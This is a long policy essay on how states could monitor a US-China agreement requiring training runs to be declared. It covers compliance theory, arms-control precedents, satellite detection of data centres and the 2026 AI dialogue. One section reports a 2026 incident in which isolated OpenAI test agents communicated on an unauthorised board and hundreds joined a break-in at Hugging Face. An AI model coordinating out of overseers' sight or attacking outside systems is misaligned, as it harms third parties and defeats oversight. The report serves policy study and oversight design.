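An undeclared training run falls into the same category as a secret nuclear weapons programme. In the reference case, the victim is the other state, which loses the warning it was promised and has a strong reason to want the information. Nobody would notice any harm from the run itself. Even after the developer releases the model, outsiders may know who made it but not when it was trained or how much compute the training used.

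Dai defines cost as the extra effort a victim needs to discover the harm and who caused it. An exporter learns of a trade barrier in the course of business, but a government must buy satellite images, track chip sales and hire analysts to find a hidden training run, even if large data centres are easy to see.

Private monitors such as Epoch AI already exist, which suggests that an AI regime would be closer to the environmental agreements. Employees of a laboratory could also report a secret run. Both sources are useful as long as companies advertise their models and staff can talk. But private monitors are least likely to find the runs that would most worry a rival, because a government that wanted to hide a run could classify the project. Dai notes that South Africa kept about twenty years of nuclear activity largely out of public view.

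Dai's other condition raises a more serious difficulty. A state is a potential victim of its rival's secret runs, but it may also want to hide runs of its own, and inspections of both sides could expose its commercial and military secrets. In work on arms control, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Dai considers such mixed motives for environmental treaties but says less about them for nuclear weapons. They would be strong in AI, so an undeclared run belongs in the same cell as nuclear proliferation, but closer to its lower edge.

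This placement does not guarantee that an AI inspectorate will appear. In Dai's theory, when victims cannot easily detect a breach, states can either monitor each other or pay an organisation to do it. She expects them to use an organisation mainly when there are many parties, because it saves them from duplicating work. In an agreement between two countries, there is little duplication to avoid. Dai also aims to explain which arrangements governments choose, and does not claim that these catch every breach.

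### Managing compliance or enforcing it

When monitoring finds a breach, *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) advises against assuming that the state meant to cheat. It argues that states tend to comply with treaties, for several reasons. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and drawbacks each time. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and negotiation gives its ministries a chance to work out what those interests are. Once the treaty is in force, an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues whose routines are built around obeying the treaty.

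On this management view, many breaches result from unclear treaty wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes outside the government's control, rather than from a decision to cheat. The remedy is to talk with the state, help it comply, and make conduct more transparent. The prospect of detection still deters the few deliberate violators, even without sanctions, because they expect to gain less from cheating if they will be discovered.

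Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, take the enforcement view. They accept that states generally comply with their agreements and that punishment has played little part in most of them, but they object to the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore only show that most treaties require little of states.

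Downs and colleagues illustrate this selection problem with two school orchestras. One has lost 75 per cent of its rehearsals but makes as few mistakes as the other, so a member of the school board concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals has switched to easier music. For treaties, the equivalent of the music's difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

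According to Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the total quotas in the whaling treaties also roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch for most of the treaties' history. Compliance appeared nearly perfect because the rule required almost no change. Later evidence suggests that compliance was worse than it appeared, since the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its figures and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin.

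Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries would each set a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut it, but each gains more if only the other does. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even if any cheating would end cooperation for good, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 per cent.

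A similar calculation shows how the speed of detection affects the punishment needed. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 units to a state, and the chance of discovery is 59 per cent. If discovery comes too late to stop the run, the state keeps its 100 units, and the punishment must be at least 170 units to make cheating unprofitable on average (100 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 170). If discovery forces the state to abandon the run before it gains anything, a punishment of about 70 units is enough, because a 41 per cent chance of escaping discovery makes the run worth only 41 units on average (41 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 70). Early detection can therefore replace part of the punishment, consistent with the management view, but only if the state would stop when caught.

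Compliance rates cannot settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes themselves argue that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, and ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Simmons similarly argues that a rate needs a denominator, and that standing rules have no clear one. Under the reference case, a state that declared forty ordinary training runs and hid the one that mattered would have a compliance rate of almost 98 per cent.

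The management view is more convincing for runs that a developer would have announced anyway. Declaring them requires little sacrifice, and mistakes will often come from disputes about how to count FLOP. A run that a government wants to keep secret for military reasons is the hard case that Downs and colleagues have in mind, because declaring it would be a large sacrifice even though the agreement doesn't limit the run's size. A ceiling on training compute would require an even larger sacrifice, so good compliance with declaration rules would be poor evidence that a ceiling would hold.

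### Oil tankers and the choice of rule

Ronald Mitchell's 1994 article *Regime Design Matters* gets around the selection problem by comparing two rules that address the same problem in the same industry, oil pollution from tankers. Tankers used to fill empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump the water overboard with the oil that had stuck to the tank walls. One treaty rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. The other required owners to fit equipment that reduced the oily waste, either separate tanks for the seawater or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil.

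Tankers often exceeded the discharge limits. Aircraft could spot an oil slick but could rarely prove which ship had left it, and cases on the high seas were referred to the country where the ship was registered, which had little reason to prosecute. Compliance with the equipment rules was much higher, even though separate tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Mitchell found that 94 per cent of tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the two systems by 1991. Of the newer tankers, which faced stricter requirements, 98 per cent had the required equipment.

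A general willingness to obey cannot explain the difference, since many of the same governments and shipowners were subject to both kinds of rule. Mitchell attributes the difference to what he calls the compliance system. Roginko lists its three parts: the rules, the means of gathering information about compliance, and the response to a breach. Equipment was easy to inspect in port, and builders and insurers had to know about it before the ship sailed. Port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked it, which hurt the owner immediately. Because better detection and a credible penalty arrived together, the study supports the management view's emphasis on transparency but does not show that transparency alone would have been enough.

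For AI, a rule on the size of each training run is comparable to the discharge limit, because inspectors must work out the size from records of what the chips did. A rule that every advanced chip must be registered, or must contain a device that records its use, is closer to the equipment standard, because inspectors could check each chip once, at the factory or on delivery. But a registered chip can still be used in a forbidden run, whereas fitting separate tanks largely prevented the pollution. Shipowners also depended on access to foreign ports, and a state with its own chip factories would not depend on its rival in the same way.

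### When states keep a breach secret

A state that detects a breach often has reasons to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments frequently hold information about other countries' violations but fear that disclosing it would reveal something sensitive. The evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and if it were published, the violator would know which source to shut down. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma and suggest that an international organisation can ease it by receiving a government's evidence in confidence and using it to guide its own inquiries.

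In 1993, after IAEA inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, the United States supplied satellite photographs of sites that appeared to contain undeclared waste. The agency's board saw the photographs in a closed session and backed a demand for access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, and negotiations with the United States led to a freeze of its plutonium programme in 1994. The shared evidence made the accusation more credible, but exposure alone did not make North Korea comply.

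This solution would be harder to use in the reference case. A body with many member states can limit who sees a document, but here officials from both countries control the secretariat, so American intelligence about a secret Chinese run would reach China as soon as the United States shared it with the secretariat. The two countries might instead agree that either side can request access to a site without giving its evidence, but each would then have to accept that some requests will be mistaken or made to collect secrets.

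A government may also worry about what other countries will conclude from a breach. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue that exposing a violation can encourage more of them by showing other states that the rule is weaker than they had believed. Kaplow (2014) offers some support for this. He theorizes that a regime's record of compliance influences later compliance when states obey on condition that others do the same, and he reports strong support for this theory in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. If that also applies to AI, announcing that one state had hidden a training run could lead others to start their own. Staying silent would avoid this for a time, but the damage could be worse if the secret came out later.

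A government that detects a violation may stay silent because it needs the violator's goodwill. In 1979, a US Vela satellite detected a flash that may have been a nuclear test. A US finding that Israel had tested a weapon would have embarrassed a close partner in the year that Israel signed a peace treaty with Egypt. The US government did not announce the detection, and the public learned of it about a month later from a television report. A lack of public accusations under a treaty is therefore weak evidence that nobody has broken it.

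### What publicity did to an AI company

The most detailed recent example of publicity in AI involves a company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its source four days later, when it found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

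METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, published their own reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI changed its conduct that summer. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, matching a commitment by its competitor Anthropic.

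The independent reports can explain only part of this, because OpenAI announced the pause eight days before they appeared and started its largest run two days after they appeared. Hugging Face's disclosure in July is a more plausible cause, but OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, which gave it another reason for caution. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators came after the reports, but it also came after a similar promise from Anthropic. Publicity probably contributed to these decisions, though nobody can say how much.

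Even a clearer result would be weak evidence about states. A company has customers who can leave and a government that can investigate it, as Senator Josh Hawley began to do in September. No higher authority can investigate the United States or China, and either could classify the records an outside investigator would need. OpenAI also had no apparent strategic interest in the break-in, so it gave up no advantage by admitting it. A government that hides a training run does so on purpose, and confessing would end the secrecy it wanted. The incident is a better guide to how states might handle an accident, which is what incident channels between governments are for, than to how they would respond to an accusation of cheating.

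## Monitoring by each state on its own

A government that hides a training run has no reason to admit it, so a rival that suspects one has to start with what it can find out by itself. Self-help monitoring is what a state does with its own means, without the cooperation of the state it watches. Treaties call these means "national technical means". Satellites that photograph missile fields are the best-known example, and radars that track missile tests are another.

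### Between espionage and inspection

Intelligence agencies do most of the monitoring that states carry out on their own, often with the same tools they use for espionage. Monitoring is narrower than espionage because it checks a particular claim or commitment rather than gathering anything a government would like to know about another. A treaty can also give some monitoring methods legal protection that ordinary spying lacks, but an American agent inside a Chinese laboratory would be breaking Chinese law even if he reported only on training runs.

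In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) count satellites, spies and intercepted messages as unilateral monitoring because none of these needs the watched state's permission. Inspections and measuring devices inside a building do need permission, so they are cooperative checks.

Outside observers can see some evidence about a data centre for themselves, but other evidence depends on disclosure. Anyone with a satellite image can study the substation that feeds a data centre, but only the power company has the meter readings. Chinese analysts can read the building permit for an American data centre only because a local government publishes it. A state that monitors an open society on its own therefore relies partly on practices that the society could change. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States believed during the Cold War that its openness put it at a disadvantage,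 which is one reason it pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

### What the treaties of 1972 protected

Before the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences in 1972, researchers had worked extensively on ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The two governments settled on national technical means and agreed to protect them.

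Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) provided that each side would monitor the other by its own technical means, in keeping with international law. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. The agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, included the same promises.

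Under the ban on interference, blinding a satellite over a missile field would itself have been a breach. The ban on concealment covered hiding weapons from the other side's monitoring, but neither side had to change its current practices for building, assembling or overhauling weapons, so a factory that already assembled missiles indoors could go on doing so. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss doubts about compliance and cases of unintended interference.

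The treaty's limits suited monitoring from above. It banned mobile land-based missile defences and those based at sea, in the air or in space. This left mostly fixed launchers and large radars, which analysts could count in photographs. For example, each side could place radars around its capital in no more than six circular areas, each at most three kilometres across. Photographs could also help monitor a limit on the number or size of large data centres, but not a limit on the FLOP of a training run, because they do not show how much computing the chips have done.

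Coe and Vaynman classify the 1972 agreements as relying on unilateral monitoring. But they also list acting without concealment among the ways a state can cooperate with states that monitor it, so the agreements' promise not to conceal was a small act of cooperation. The United States and China could make the same promise about data centres. It would be less useful than it was for missiles, because chips are normally kept indoors and an exemption for current building practices would let them stay there.

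### When a state's own monitoring is enough

Coe and Vaynman use a model of two states to work out when unilateral monitoring can support an agreement. State A monitors state B, which may arm. The states bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in each period, for as long as peace lasts. In each period, A either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or proposes a division of the issues. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. If an investment fails, B can try again in the next period. A's monitoring may miss an investment, but in the model it never raises a false alarm.

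Without an agreement, B invests and A may respond with war or an arms race. Under an agreement, A offers B a better division and B refrains from arming. Coe and Vaynman call the deal "closed" if A relies on its own monitoring and "open" if B also gives access. In slightly simplified notation, a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols mean the following:

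- δ is the discount factor, the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A's own monitoring reveals an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the value that the deal saves by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has armed.
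- V is what B can expect if the deal collapses while it is still unarmed.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.

The left side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward if it learns that B cheated. A learns this if the investment succeeds, because the model assumes that B will then show its new strength to bargain, or if the investment fails and A's monitoring detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from arming, minus the cost.

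Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1. If the gain from arming, W − V, is 3, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.22. The left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the deal requires a τ of at least 0.16. If the gain doubles to 6, the right side rises to 0.49 and the detection required, τ, roughly triples to about 0.49.

These are chances per period. If B cheated for four periods without success, A would have about a 50 per cent chance of catching it at the lower level of detection and 93 per cent at the higher one. Monitoring that misses most of what happens in any one period can therefore deter a government, if the government would need many periods to succeed.

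The speed of arming matters as much as the gain. With a gain of 3, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the required detection from 0.16 to 0.43. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough that B can achieve little before A can react. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less so for AI once the data centre exists, because a very large site can complete a training run in days.

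The reference case is easier in one respect. Because Daley's agreement would not limit declared runs, a state that cheats gains only the advantage of a secretly trained model, which is probably worth less than a forbidden weapon. But a state might keep the finished model secret and use it for espionage, for instance. The agreement would then need better monitoring than the formula suggests, because the formula is based on the assumption that success exposes the cheating.

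### Why access can rule out a deal

If A's own monitoring is too weak, B can give A more access. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible if access revealed nothing except whether B was arming. This holds even when B could quickly build a decisive weapon, because B would lose nothing by accepting inspections strict enough to detect any arming.

Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement that relies on inspections therefore needs enough access to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. When it is severe, any level of access is either too little to deter cheating or too much to keep the inspecting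 state in the agreement.

The upper limit on access can also be written as a condition. If X is what A can expect from a conflict that it starts while B is open to inspection, an open deal requires

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of the disputed issues over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side combines what A could gain by exploiting its access with what B could gain by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. If the sum exceeds 10, no division of the issues can satisfy both. In the example where the gain from arming is 6, if A expects 6 without a deal and B expects 3 unarmed or 9 armed, the condition holds only when X is at most about 6.5. If inspections taught A enough to raise X to 7, no open deal would be possible, however reliably the inspectors caught cheating.

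Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not rely on its own monitoring of Iraq. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and it learned of some of what remained only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at these kinds of sites. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

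Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use. Inspectors could have distinguished civilian from military use, as Allied supervision of Germany had shown. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties lasted until Japan and Germany abandoned them in the 1930s.

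The Cold War produced agreements of both types. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Satellites were not enough to verify the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

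The Iraqi case is the most convincing, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show that his officials worried in private about what inspectors might reveal. Elsewhere the evidence is mostly what officials said about inspections, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy as the objection. Coe and Vaynman add that the three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

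Their theory suggests that access to AI data centres would be sensitive, because the chips process the code and weights that states and companies most want to protect. Access to military sites would be even more sensitive, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. States would reach an agreement more easily if they could learn enough from outside the data centres.

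### Finding large data centres

Private analysts already show part of what a state could monitor on its own. Epoch AI's public tracker began with 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracker covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, so coverage of other countries is probably lower.

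Epoch AI's analysts find possible AI data centres through news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases. They then study satellite images and any permits they can find. A large AI data centre usually has cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish it from a warehouse or a factory. A series of images also shows when builders clear the land and finish the roofs.

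To estimate a site's size, the analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. This indicates how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers can use. They then estimate the number of chips from that power and what they know about which chips the owner has bought. Epoch AI calculates that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

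The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of electrical power for its computers and as much computing power as about 81,000 H100 chips. If the usual margin applies, the electrical power could be between about 120 and 240 megawatts. The range for computing power is wider still, because there is also uncertainty about the chips.

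Errors can be larger when analysts misread what they see. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Several kinds of evidence help catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Another government might struggle to reproduce estimates like these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images.

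Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centres are harder to find because they look much more like other buildings. The estimate rests on a single public study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult.

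An analyst can estimate how large a training run a site could support from the site's size and the chip speed and utilisation in the earlier worked example, assuming that the site devotes all its chips to one run.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 700,000 | about 4 days | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
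| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | about 36 days | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Site at the 10-megawatt line | 10,000 | about 290 days | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP at a single site within four months would require about 24,000 chips. A site of that size is more than twice as large as the smallest that satellites reliably find, so satellites would probably detect an ordinary data centre used this way. But developers can also divide a run among several sites, as Google did for its Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that searching for large buildings would be enough against a determined state.

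The 10-megawatt threshold also covers fewer capabilities each year as algorithms improve. Even if algorithms become only three times more efficient each year, the low end of the estimates mentioned earlier, a capability that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need only a 10-megawatt site in about two years, without better chips. The largest runs will remain visible for longer because the leading developers keep building larger sites.

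Searching for sites above 10 megawatts also turns up many suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centres worldwide, which is probably too low. Most data centres do work other than AI training, and cryptocurrency mines draw power just as steadily. A government would need further evidence to decide which sites to investigate.

### Chips, publications and people

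Chip sales are one source of such evidence. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Analysts can therefore estimate a country's chip output from its inputs. Epoch AI has calculated, for example, that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

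Counting chips is easier than locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million chips running at the speed in the worked example could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

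Sales records also favour the countries that host the suppliers. The US government can demand them from American companies without asking China, while China has less access to records of chips that American companies sell at home. Tracking each chip after its sale usually requires the owner's consent.

Published research can reveal how a developer trained a model, though usually after the run is over. Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini in several data centres on groups of 4,096 chips each, but not how many groups it had used. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates of 12 to 19 groups, which would be about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. A halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that this pointed to a secret bomb programme. If leading AI researchers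 stopped publishing, the reason would be harder to infer, because companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons.

People who work on a project can explain its purpose, which satellite images can't show. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence, including human sources, as one of six approaches that could each provide evidence of compliance, and satellite images only as a supplement. They say the effectiveness of intelligence is unclear and its evidence would be harder for third parties to check. Nobody has published a minimum size of training run that human sources would reveal. Smaller projects generally have fewer witnesses, but a single well-placed employee might still expose one, and a large project could stay secret if its staff are loyal.

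### From a building to a training run

All these sources give better evidence that a state could carry out a large training run than that it is doing so. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its hardware and notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. It often does not know which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates from the outside how many chips China has. It argues that the US government cannot know how China uses them without more information, such as records that identify the customers.

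At the speed in the worked example, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could complete about ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. An analyst who knew only the site's size and power could not tell whether it had completed ten or none, because it might have spent the whole year answering customers' questions.

In the reference case, a state monitoring on its own can therefore get early warning of new computing capacity but little warning of a particular training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a government that watched construction would often have a year or more to respond. Once a site was running, the rival state could start a training run there with no change visible from outside. Daley's agreement requires advance declarations of individual runs, and a government could not check by satellite whether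 every run had been declared.

A closed deal on AI would therefore be more plausible if it covered things analysts can count, such as very large data centres. It would also be cruder, because a state could stay within a limit on new sites and still train whatever it liked in its existing ones.

### Why better sensors may not be enough

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on how states use them. A new sensor that works without the watched state's consent widens the range of agreements states can reach. For example, a satellite that could detect smaller objects, or photograph them more often, might allow limits on those objects. Signing would not make the watched state more vulnerable, because the other side would be taking the pictures anyway.

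If a sensor needs the watched state's consent, making it more capable can make that state more likely to refuse it, because it may collect more secrets along with the evidence of compliance. Vaynman argues that the watched state needs what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that it can limit what a device records and confirm that the limit holds. To provide this assurance, the monitoring state might have to explain how its device works, which could expose its own secrets. A crude instrument that both sides understand may therefore be more acceptable than an advanced one.

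Vaynman also considers technologies that help states conceal things. These make agreements less likely, because the monitoring side needs more access to reach the same confidence, and more access exposes more secrets. Her conclusions about small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing are mixed but quite pessimistic, since verification may become more effective while states become less willing to allow it.

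Drones can show AI data centres in more detail than satellites can, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is operating. But a drone has to enter the airspace of the country it observes, and a rival government can refuse entry. A government that allows the flights also gives the other side a close view of whatever stands next to the data centre.

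## Consultation and incident notification

Consultation is regular or on-demand exchange between states about their conduct and about incidents, without a duty to limit anything. Satellites can show a government where its rival's large data centres are, but not whether the chips inside are training a model. The government can accept the uncertainty, accuse its rival, or ask, and consultation gives it a channel for asking.

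Consultation can continue for decades without producing new commitments, whereas negotiation aims at them and ends when the parties sign or give up. In notification, one state tells another about an event or a plan and need not discuss it. In an inspection, someone goes to a site to look. American officials would be engaging in consultation if they asked what Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was being used for. China would be giving notification if it announced a training run there, and an American technician who read the site's records would be carrying out an inspection.

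### Asking before accusing

Consultation can make weak evidence more useful. In the earlier example, analysts watching 100 data centres were right about only one suspicion in eleven. Suppose their government asks the other side about each suspicion before acting on it. Suppose also that the other side can clear up 90 per cent of the false alarms, for instance by showing a customer's contract, and can pass off a real secret run as innocent 30 per cent of the time. About two in five of the remaining suspicions will then be right.

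Asking for explanations also lowers the chance of catching the secret run, from 20 to 14 per cent a month, or from 59 to 45 per cent over four months, because some false explanations succeed. Each question reveals what the asker has noticed, which gives a cheat time to hide the rest. If a cheat could explain away a secret run as easily as an honest government explains a false alarm, the share of correct suspicions would stay at one in eleven. Answers therefore help only when they include something that an innocent site can supply more easily than a guilty one.

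### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission for such questions in their 1972 treaty on missile defences. It also dealt with the agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They considered doubts about compliance, exchanged information voluntarily, worked out procedures for dismantling weapons and could discuss amendments. The commission could not rule on who was right, because every decision needed both sides' consent.

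Neither side could publish the commission's proceedings without the other's agreement. This privacy let a government explain itself, or quietly change a practice, without appearing to admit wrongdoing, but it also made the commission hard to defend at home. Critics in the United States accused it of letting Soviet violations pass, and in 1978 the State Department gave Congress a summary of the disputes.

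One of these disputes began in 1973, when the United States saw the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. Silos for additional long-range missiles would have broken the agreement on offensive weapons. The Soviet delegation replied that the new silos were hardened control posts for launching existing missiles. This gave American intelligence analysts a specific claim to check, but they confirmed it only gradually, and the United States did not close the matter until 1977.

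Both countries raised questions. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view during construction work, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide missile defences. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States did not believe this and in 1984 publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989, when relations had improved.

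The radar dispute resembles the AI problem more closely than the silo dispute does. Both sides knew the building existed but disagreed about its purpose, as states might disagree about a data centre whose owner says it only answers customers' questions. Consultation cleared up a mistaken suspicion about the silos, but it could not make the Soviet government give up its false explanation of the radar.

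The commission is also weak evidence that consultation comes before binding rules, since a binding treaty created it. Its members could argue about silos and radars because a written agreement set out what was allowed. The United States and China have no such agreement for AI, so an official asked about a secret training run could truthfully reply that it didn't violate one.

### The US-China record in 2026

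American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Joe Biden. A few days after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

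Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the White House's account of that summit emphasised practical deals, while China's emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. The leaders discussed the AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two sides had established the dialogue and might meet again in two months. He said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry confirmed that its negotiators had held their first talks on AI with the United States.

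Trump played down the subject on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to the Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*. Xi said the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The visit nevertheless produced an agreement. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for "SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two commitments but uses the term "artificial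 intelligence" instead of "super intelligence".

The two governments give different accounts of whether they agreed on the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the phrase used by the American side, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The disagreement could matter in a crisis if one government argued that a failure of an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident" and so did not have to be reported. It hardly matters if the two terms mean the same thing.

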